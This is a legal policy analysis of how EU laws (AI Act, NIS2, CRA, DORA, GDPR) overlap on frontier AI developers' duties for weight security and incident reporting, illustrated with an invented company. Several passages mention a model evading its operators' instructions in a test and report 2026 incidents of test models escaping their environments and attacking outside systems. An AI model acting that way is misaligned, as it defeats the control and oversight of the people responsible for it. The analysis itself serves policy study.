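# How EU cybersecurity and AI laws overlap on the duties of frontier model developers

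## The laws, the bodies and the basic terms

A company that develops one of the most capable AI models and offers it in the European Union falls under several EU laws. The AI Act regulates the model. Two cybersecurity laws, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), can apply to the company's networks and to the software it sells. A third, DORA, affects it through customers in the financial sector, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the personal data it handles. Legislators adopted these laws between 2016 and 2024 to address different problems, mostly without AI developers in mind. One company may therefore have to secure the same computers under several laws and report the same break-in to several authorities.

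Some of these duties affect catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties, major attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control over an AI system. This risk depends partly on how well developers protect their model weights and how soon someone outside the company learns of a dangerous incident, and the details of the law have a considerable effect on both.

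### Model weights

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, which takes enormous computing power for the most capable models. Running the finished model takes much less computing power and requires only the weights, fairly ordinary software and enough suitable chips. Anyone who copies the weights therefore has nearly everything that the training produced.

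The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Request filters and staff who look for abusive accounts cover only the copy on the developer's own servers. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as help with a weapon, but the thief can weaken those refusals by training the model a little further.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its model. A company can issue new passwords after a leak or patch a software flaw, but a stolen model runs on machines the developer does not control, and the thief can make more copies. The harm is limited somewhat because many thieves lack the hardware to run the model, and it shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. Still, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon keeps that ability after a better model comes out. Prevention therefore matters far more than response. A report after the theft can help only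 indirectly, for instance by warning other developers about the method of attack.

An EU act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give its reasons and guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own. *Recital 115* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release and theft among the dangers that developers should consider. It says developers can protect against these dangers by securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

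### Frontier models and systemic risk

A "frontier model", in everyday use, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The closest category in EU law is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The test for it is largely relative, since *Recital 111* of the AI Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models on other criteria.

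Unless the Commission changes the threshold, it stays fixed while the best models keep improving, so the category gradually takes in models that are no longer at the frontier. For catastrophic risk, this errs on the side of caution.

The European Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, defines systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact. This is broader than catastrophic risk. *Recital 110* of the AI Act covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, interference with critical infrastructure and problems controlling a model that does not follow human intent, but it also mentions bias, disinformation and illegal content.

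A shorter list comes from the Code of Practice, the voluntary 2025 code by which model providers can show that they meet the Act's duties. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, providers who follow the code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission said the Act's extra duties are meant to address the same four, as well as threats to fundamental rights.

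Article 55 of the Act sets out those extra duties. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as AI events that lead to any of a list of grave harms. The other four laws most often duplicate the security and reporting duties.

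### The five laws

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law, so details and penalties can vary by country. NIS2 is the only directive among the five laws.

**The AI Act** is a regulation on the safety of AI and its effects on people's rights. It regulates AI systems, meaning applications, according to their level of risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples ranging from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applicants, to systems with little or no regulation. A separate chapter covers AI models, which fall outside these levels. The Act binds providers wherever they are based, so an American or Chinese developer that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a French one (Article 2, in *AI Act Redline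 Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up version of the amended text).

**NIS2** is the directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important organisations, for example in energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. It requires them to manage cyber risk and to report serious cyber events, known in NIS2 as significant incidents. In *EU cybersecurity policies*, the European Commission says a common law is needed because attacks cross borders, and an attack on a critical facility in one country can affect the whole EU. Member states had until 18 October 2024 to put the directive into national law. In January 2026 the Commission proposed changes to it, partly to simplify the rules on which country has jurisdiction.

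**DORA**, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is a regulation meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms working through cyberattacks and technical failures. It has applied since January 2025. Most of its duties fall on financial firms. It affects their technology suppliers mainly through the contracts that the firms must sign with them, but EU authorities also directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. An AI developer that sells model access to a bank can count as a technology supplier.

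**The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)** is a regulation on the security of hardware and software products. It mainly binds manufacturers, who must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and report certain events. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages, and the reporting duties started well before most other duties.

**The GDPR**, the oldest of these laws, has applied since May 2018. It protects personal data and binds organisations that process it, including many outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. It requires them to keep the data secure and report breaches, though it is not a cybersecurity law. For an AI developer, the data include customers' accounts and often what they type into a chatbot. The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, with narrow exceptions for using sensitive data to detect bias and for some uses of personal data in regulatory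 sandboxes, which are supervised test environments.

Rules for particular sectors, such as medical devices and machinery, come on top when a developer's AI ends up in those products.

### Organisations, products and models

These laws regulate different things. NIS2 and DORA cover organisations, including their management, networks, staff and suppliers. The CRA covers products that people can buy or download, and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers the models themselves. The GDPR covers personal data, wherever the data go.

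*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) makes a related distinction between the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard covers an organisation's own processes, while the Act ties duties to roles, such as provider or deployer, and to putting AI on the market or using it. A company could be certified under the standard and still break the Act, or comply with the Act without meeting the standard.

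If intruders found a flaw in a coding tool that an AI developer sells, used it to enter the developer's own network, and copied the weights of its best model, three laws would address different parts of the incident. NIS2 would cover the attack on the organisation's systems, the CRA the flaw in the product, and the AI Act the failure to protect the model. The GDPR might not apply if the intruders took no personal data.

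Suppose a model starts evading its operators' instructions during a test, while every server works normally and no outsider is involved. The cybersecurity laws do not obviously apply, because nobody has attacked anything. Of the five laws, only the AI Act includes loss of control among its stated concerns, so the regulation of a large part of catastrophic risk depends on that one law.

### The authorities

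The **AI Office** is the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, not an independent agency. The Act's definitions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treat any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. National authorities have no part in enforcing the rules on these models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has also supervised many of the AI systems that companies build on their own models, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and finance. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The office also runs a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations, one of the few sources of early warning that do not depend on the company deciding to report.

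**ENISA**, the EU's cybersecurity agency, dates from 2005 and has had a permanent mandate since 2019. It supports member states, EU institutions and businesses in applying NIS2 and the CRA, and helps with cybersecurity certification. ENISA does not supervise AI developers.

A **CSIRT** is a national computer security incident response team. Every member state has at least one. CSIRTs receive reports of cyber incidents and help the organisations under attack, so they are probably the most useful of these bodies to a developer in the middle of a break-in. Their expertise is in networks and software, so it would be odd for them to receive a report about a model's dangerous behaviour.

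**Market surveillance authorities** are national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU rules and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. They enforce the CRA for products and the AI Act for AI systems that the AI Office does not supervise. Several countries set up their AI Act authorities late, which was one reason for the 2026 amendments. Other authorities supervise compliance with NIS2, DORA and the GDPR.

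### The AI Omnibus

The AI Act in force in December 2026 is the 2024 law as amended by the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, describes it as one part of a wider package. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the news site EUbusiness, reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply.

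The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by one year for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and widened the AI Office's supervision of AI systems.

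The amending law does not change Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which define models with systemic risk and set out their providers' duties. For frontier developers, this is more important than the changes the law did make. The delay that drew most of the attention concerns applications, and the duty to protect model weights has applied without interruption since August 2025.

It did change the standing of the Code of Practice slightly. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal validity through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. According to Recital 41, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, unlike official standards in EU product law. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, including this one. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21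 signatories, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. These developers have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them.

The AI Omnibus is separate from the Digital Omnibus, a proposal in the same package that covers data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting. The Digital Omnibus is still under negotiation and would create a single entry point, a portal run by ENISA for reports due under several laws. Until legislators adopt it, companies have to follow the existing rules.

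### The dates

The AI Act dates below come from *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, and the European Commission's guidelines for model providers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 18 October 2024 | Deadline for national laws under NIS2 |
| 10 December 2024 | The CRA enters into force |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA starts to apply |
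| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice (voluntary) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the CRA start to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
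| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk AI uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | Most remaining CRA duties start to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers of the most advanced models had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission answer, most of the relevant companies had signed the Code of Practice and were implementing it by the end of that year. Enforcement is only four months old, so any assessment of the system must rely mostly on the texts and a few incidents.

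### Adding to the controls, or taking from them

Lawmakers have so far treated overlap mainly as a burden on business. Recital 4 of the AI Omnibus calls on authorities to avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement "in order to enable AI innovation". A separate question is whether these laws together strengthen or weaken controls on catastrophic risk.

A second law might catch problems that the first one misses, since an authority that examines a company's networks will notice things that an evaluator of models will not. But it might also require the few engineers who understand an attack to spend the first day of it writing reports, or give more people a description of the vulnerability.

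It seems fairest to judge a rule by what it changes. A rule adds to the controls if it makes a developer protect its weights better than it otherwise would, or if it gets a warning to someone who can act on it and would otherwise have heard later or never. A rule that only repeats a duty the developer already fulfils adds almost nothing, and complying with it may take up the security team's time.

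## What each law covers in a frontier AI company

Larkfield, an invented company, illustrates how the scope rules apply. It has its headquarters and 840 staff in California, and another 60 staff in Dublin. It runs a chat service in the browser, offers an app for phones and laptops, and sells access to an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its model. One flagship model, trained with 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations, serves all three. Larkfield has also published the weights of a smaller model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, for anyone to download. It has never released its strongest model, which staff in both offices use to write code and plan experiments.

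The GDPR covers the accounts and conversations behind all three services. It may also apply to the weights, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. DORA affects Larkfield mainly through customers such as banks. The AI Act, NIS2 and the CRA need more explanation because each has its own test, and an asset can meet one test but not another.

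### The released models under the AI Act

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models binds providers that place such models on the EU market. Article 3 defines these models by their generality and their competence at many distinct tasks, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Both of Larkfield's public models meet these criteria. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

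Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines' examples include an API, a download from a repository, a web chatbot and a mobile app, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Larkfield's three services all run on the flagship, so they count as one placement with one set of model duties. If a customer builds an AI agent on the API, the law regulates the agent separately from the model, often with a different company responsible for each, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

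The flagship is thirty times the 10^25 threshold, so the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to Recital 112 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore receive a notification while a model is still in training, earlier than almost any other warning under these laws. Larkfield may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells Larkfield. If it disagrees, they apply from the day the model met the threshold, so a rejected argument does not delay them.

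The open-weight model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its developer has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. If the licence is open, the model is not monetised, and the weights and architecture are public, the developer does not have to keep a technical file for authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. However, the Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact equalled those of the most advanced models. The open-source exemptions would then no longer apply.

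Anyone who downloads the open-weight model can train it further, but the Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests requires far less, so nobody has a model provider's duties for the resulting copy, though other rules may apply to an application that contains it.

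Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the computing-power threshold can miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch costly models with little role in society. For catastrophic risk, catching too many costly models does little harm. A more worrying gap is that some dangerous models never count as general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Its smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the guidelines' figure, but it doesn't count as general-purpose under the guidelines because it works on protein sequences and structures, not human language.

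Qureshi and colleagues judged, on a subjective scale, that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. The Commission can apply those criteria only to a model that already counts as general-purpose.

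### Whether selling model access makes Larkfield a cloud provider

NIS2 applies to organisations above a certain size that are of a type listed in its annexes. AI developers are not listed, and the closest entry is cloud computing service providers. NIS2 defines a cloud service, roughly, as one that gives customers remote access to a large, elastic pool of shared computing resources, which they can administer on demand. Recital 33 includes software and applications among those resources and describes on-demand administration as the customer's ability to obtain capacity without human involvement on the provider's side.

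The API fits this fairly well. A customer can open an account and send anywhere from ten requests to ten million, and the capacity available to them on Larkfield's shared chips grows automatically.

The contrary reading is that the customer buys answers rather than computing resources. The customer cannot choose a machine or install software, and administers only its access keys and spending limits. If remote use of someone else's software were enough, most online services would be cloud services, and the separate entries in NIS2 for search engines, online marketplaces and social networks would be largely redundant.

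The contrary reading seems stronger for the chat service than for the API. It becomes much weaker if Larkfield also rents out dedicated capacity or lets customers train their own versions of its models, since those customers do control computing resources. A chat service that searches the whole web might also fit the entry for online search engines. NIS2 also lists research organisations, meaning those whose main goal is applied research for commercial use. That entry might suit a laboratory that sells nothing yet, but it hardly suits Larkfield.

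NIS2 generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Larkfield, with 900 staff, is well above that threshold, and as a large cloud provider it would be an "essential" entity, the more strictly supervised class. A laboratory with 40 staff, billions from investors and no sales would normally be too small, unless a larger company's figures were counted with its own. It could still have duties under the AI Act if it trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, because the Act's duties on models with systemic risk have no minimum company size.

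This classification matters a great deal for the protection of weights. Article 21 of NIS2 requires an organisation to secure the systems it uses for its operations as well as those that deliver its services, with no exception for unreleased research. If the API makes Larkfield a cloud provider, this duty plausibly extends to the training cluster and to the storage that holds the strongest model. Otherwise, NIS2 may not apply to those systems at all. The company's structure could complicate this, because NIS2 binds the legal entity that provides the service. If a Dublin subsidiary sells the API while the Californian parent keeps the weights, the parent could argue that it is only the subsidiary's supplier.

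### The app, the API and bare weights under the CRA

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements". The term covers hardware and software, including components sold separately, if their expected use involves a data connection to a device or network. Larkfield's app is plainly such a product, and so is the small code library that programmers install to call the API.

A product also includes its remote data processing. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, summarises this as processing at a distance by software that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs for one of its functions. The app cannot answer a question without the servers that run the flagship, so on a plain reading those servers, and the copy of the weights loaded on them, are part of the product. Larkfield thus brings part of its most sensitive infrastructure under the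 CRA by releasing a phone app. The training cluster stays outside because the app works without it.

The browser chat and the API are harder cases when no installed software is involved. Taylor Wessing gives the example of recruiting software that runs on a cloud platform, and treats the cloud service as a product with digital elements because it constantly exchanges data with company databases. But under the CRA's recitals, cloud services count only when they meet the definition of remote data processing for a product, and the recitals refer to NIS2 for software sold as an online service. On that reading, a browser chat with no accompanying app is outside the CRA, but the same servers come under it once an app depends on them. This seems the better reading, though it makes coverage depend on something as incidental as how the service is packaged.

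Bare weights fit the CRA badly because it defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a weights file consists of numbers. Developers usually publish some code with the weights, and that code would count as software. A court might also decide that a model cannot sensibly be separated from the program that runs it. Even then, the open-source exception might apply, which exempts free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise. Foundations that support commercially used open-source projects have lighter duties under the CRA.

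What counts as monetising matters more for the code library than for the weights. Larkfield gives the library away, but its purpose is to bring in paying API customers. One sign of commercial activity mentioned in the CRA's recitals is that software serves as a platform for selling other services. Article 26 calls for Commission guidance on remote data processing and open-source software, and most of Larkfield's position depends on those two points.

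### Research and defence

The strongest model raises different problems because the AI Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

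The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrow. Recital 25 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes the two. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions at laboratory scale and does not aim at a product. Training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would meet this definition, but work on a better training pipeline would not.

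Pistillo admits the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the GDPR's recitals count privately funded technological development as scientific research. Still, Larkfield's strongest model also writes code for the company's products, so it would be hard to call its purpose solely scientific.

Article 2(8) excludes a model from the Act while Larkfield is still training it, although the two-week notification can fall due in that period. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception does not clearly bring a model back under the Act if it breaks out of its test environment and acts on outside systems, as happened in 2026. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An escape is not a trial, and the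 model that escaped in 2026 was not serving its intended purpose.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that someone markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army builds the flagship into a planning tool, the tool is exempt, but the duties on the flagship still apply because the public uses it too. A model that Larkfield trained for one defence ministry would be less clear. The exemption mentions AI systems but not models, which suggests that the duties on models still apply. However, the Act also leaves national security to the member states, and a model supplied only to a ministry may not have been on "the market" in any ordinary sense.

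The CRA exempts products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and NIS2 lets governments exempt certain suppliers from its duties for defence work. Fewer EU duties could therefore apply to the weights of a model built for offensive hacking than to those of a public chatbot, although a ministry's secrecy rules would presumably fill some of the gap.

### Whether internal use counts as placing on the market

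Everyone agrees that the AI Act's model duties apply once Larkfield releases a model in the EU, but there is disagreement about whether they apply to an unreleased model that staff use every day.

On one reading, a developer's duties under the AI Act begin only when it releases a model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), interprets the Act as regulating only models on the EU market and excluding earlier research and development. Article 2(1) supports this, since it covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models mentions only placing on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also puts research, development and prototyping before release outside the Act.

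The Commission's guidelines suggest a wider reading, because they count a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The two statements are compatible for most companies, where using a model to run the business is different from researching it. In a frontier laboratory the two activities largely overlap, because research is the laboratory's business. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to explain providers' duties during development but included no significant explanation in the final text.

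Pistillo also argues for the wider reading, citing Recital 97. Under that recital, a provider who builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Larkfield's strongest model would therefore be on the market once the company gives its Dublin engineers a coding assistant based on it. The Act's rules for AI systems might cover the assistant anyway, but would require little, because coding is not on the list of high-risk uses. Only the duties on models include securing the weights and reporting serious incidents.

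Recital 97 also weakens the argument, because it exempts from the duties purely internal processes that are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. Larkfield would say that its engineers could manage without the assistant, and a regulator would answer that the assistant writes the software Larkfield's customers pay for. The argument is also circular, since the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models until they are on the market, and the dispute is about when that happens. Recitals can only clarify an article, not override it. Pistillo acknowledges that applying "placing on the market" to internal use strains the phrase's ordinary meaning, but replies that excluding internal models would regulate a company's weaker internal systems and leave out its most capable ones.

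In September 2026, after test models at OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside systems, the Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He said that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets it, and that the Act needs an update if the research exemption is that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that gets out.

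The Commission's position seems plausible for Larkfield's coding assistant but much less so for a model that staff have only tested. A company needs to know whether a new model is covered before deciding how well to guard it, which a case-by-case approach doesn't allow. The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, Pistillo notes, and the evaluation group METR estimated in 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

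The gap is smaller for a model that Larkfield intends to release. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Even the two-week notification duty may not apply to a model that Larkfield never intends to release, since the Commission's FAQ describes that duty as applying to models intended for the EU market. By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

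### The assets side by side

Larkfield's app is subject to the most laws. The AI Act, the CRA and the GDPR all apply to it, and NIS2 also covers its servers if Larkfield is a cloud provider. Far fewer duties apply to a model still in training. The AI Act may require only the two-week notification, and the other three laws do not apply if Larkfield is not a cloud provider and neither the training data nor the weights contain personal data. The stripped copy of the open-weight model can fall outside all four laws, as long as nobody builds it into a product or service.

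| Asset | AI Act | NIS2 | CRA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship model | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | If Larkfield is a cloud provider | Only the copy that serves the app | Depends on the weights |
| Browser chat | Yes | Disputed | Probably not by itself | Yes |
| API | Yes | Probably | Probably not by itself; the installed library may count | Yes, if requests contain personal data |
| Downloadable app | Yes | Its servers, if Larkfield is a cloud provider | Yes, with the servers it needs | Yes |
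| Open-weight model | Yes, reduced duties | No | Doubtful | Depends on the weights |
| Stranger's stripped copy of it | No model duties if the extra training stays under a third | No | Doubtful | Depends on the weights |
| Strongest model, in daily staff use | Disputed | If Larkfield is a cloud provider | No | Depends on the weights and on what staff enter |
| New model, still in training | Notification once Larkfield knows that it will pass 10^25 operations; little else | If Larkfield is a cloud provider | No | Depends on the training data and the weights |

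## Where one law stands in for another, and where the work is done twice

Larkfield's app can fall under four laws, but the company does not have to do all the compliance work four times. EU legislators have several ways to let one law, or one piece of evidence, stand in for another. Most of these help banks and makers of high-risk AI systems, and very few help frontier model developers.

### DORA in place of NIS2

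Under Article 4 of NIS2, an EU law for a particular sector replaces the matching NIS2 rules for the organisations it covers if it requires them to manage cyber risk or report serious cyber events and its rules are at least equivalent in effect. NIS2 supervision of those matters also stops applying. DORA has this status for financial firms under its Article 1(2). A bank that would otherwise come under both laws therefore runs one risk-management system, built to DORA's rules, and deals with its financial supervisor.

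DORA does not displace the GDPR, and NIS2 applies again if a financial firm also sells something NIS2 covers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the Digital Omnibus proposals, gives the example of a financial institution that also provides managed security services and loses personal data in an attack. The institution may have to notify authorities under DORA, NIS2, the GDPR and a directive on the resilience of critical organisations.

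Larkfield is not a financial firm, so it keeps whatever NIS2 duties it has, even if banks buy half of its API capacity. The AI Act probably does not displace NIS2 either, because it is not specific to one sector and its security duty is narrower. Article 55 covers a model and its physical infrastructure, while Article 21 of NIS2 extends to backups, staff training and much else across the organisation.

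### CRA compliance and certificates as proof

Under Article 12 of the CRA, both the CRA and the AI Act continue to apply, but proof of cybersecurity under the CRA can count under the AI Act. Suppose one of Larkfield's customers builds a hiring app on the flagship. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Article 15 of the AI Act will require the app to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The app is also a product under the CRA. If it meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements, and its maker shows in the CRA declaration of conformity that this achieves the security level Article 15 requires, the app also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

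This arrangement does not cover accuracy and robustness, as Taylor Wessing points out, so the maker must still show separately that the app ranks candidates reliably. In most cases, one assessment under the AI Act's procedure covers both laws, but for some products that the CRA lists as important or critical, the CRA's procedure still governs the cybersecurity part.

Under the CRA's recitals, manufacturers should include attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data, in their risk assessments. This partly answers the worry that ordinary product security has little to do with such attacks. Whether the CRA resolves the rest of that worry depends on how demanding the technical standards turn out to be.

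The AI Omnibus copied the rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to its recitals, this makes the rule more visible and does not change the relationship between the two laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, the new paragraph became applicable on 2 August 2026, but it is not needed yet, because neither Article 15 nor the CRA's essential requirements will bind the maker of the hiring app before December 2027.

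Similarly, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 42*, an EU cybersecurity certificate creates a presumption that a high-risk system meets Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers that article's requirements. An authority can still find the system insecure, but it must first rebut the presumption. The CRA has a matching rule for products (Prighter's *Chapter 3*), so one certificate can count under both laws. Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation*, also expect national regulators to require operators such as power plants to buy certified products under NIS2.

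The 2026 amendments added two more ways to save work. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that limit the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices, where the law on those products already protects people equally well. Organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights can now refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment they wrote under the GDPR.

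### What counts towards Article 55

The AI Act provisions above all concern high-risk systems, but Larkfield's flagship falls in a separate category, models with systemic risk. No cybersecurity law or EU cybersecurity certificate currently counts formally towards a developer's duty to secure such a model. Article 12 of the CRA and the certificate rule in Article 42(2) of the AI Act apply only to the Article 15 cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems. The new power to limit duplicate requirements covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The amended Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that would serve both the AI Act and product law, but only for high-risk systems. NIS2 has no equivalent provision.

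Article 55(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, offers two other aids for showing compliance. One is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but none exists yet for general-purpose models. The other is the Code of Practice, which developers can rely on until a standard appears. If Larkfield signs and follows the code, it can point to the code's measures, and the AI Office has a familiar basis for checking them. Signing gives Larkfield no formal credit under NIS2, the CRA or the GDPR.

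Article 55(2), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider that uses neither to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Under this wording, Larkfield could submit its NIS2 policies or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The Commission would judge these documents on their merits and might find them persuasive, but it wouldn't have to presume that they are sufficient.

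Larkfield's own chat app comes closest to a real overlap. The CRA probably covers the servers that run the flagship model for the app, so Larkfield would have to secure them under that law from December 2027. Article 55 already requires it to do so. According to *Recital 114*, the duty to protect the model is the same whether a developer offers the model alone or embeds it in a product.

It is probably good for limiting catastrophic risk that CRA compliance does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 55. Manufacturers assess most CRA products themselves, as Canavese and colleagues explain. With such a presumption, Larkfield's own declaration about a phone app could do much to establish that it adequately protects its most dangerous publicly released model. The declaration would not cover the training cluster, where a thief might find the same weights. The disadvantage is that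 Larkfield has no certificate to aim for and has to explain many of the same controls again to a different authority.

### What Larkfield writes more than once

The table assumes that the API makes Larkfield a cloud provider under NIS2 and that all the duties have started to apply.

| Document | Where the duty comes from | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | AI Act Art. 55, NIS2 Art. 21, CRA Art. 13, GDPR Art. 35 | Substance |
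| Security policy | AI Act Art. 55, NIS2 Art. 21, CRA Annex I, GDPR Art. 32 | Mostly form |
| Supplier check | NIS2 Art. 21, CRA Art. 13, GDPR Art. 28 | Form for large suppliers, substance for code components |
| Incident file | AI Act Art. 55, NIS2 Art. 23, CRA Art. 14, GDPR Art. 33 | Mostly form after a break-in, substance when the model itself misbehaves |

Of the overlapping duties, the risk assessments look the most alike but have the least in common, because each law is concerned with different harms. Suppose thieves copied the flagship model's weights without disturbing anything else. A NIS2 assessment is largely about the company's systems and the people who depend on its services, so the theft might rank below a two-day outage. It would hardly appear in the GDPR assessment if the weights contained no personal data. The CRA assessment of the app would include it only if the thieves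 could get in through the app or its servers. Under the AI Act, the same theft could be one of the worst events on the list, because of what the thieves might do with the model. A company that used a single assessment with a single scale would have to choose between these rankings, and might well favour outages, which are more common and easier to price.

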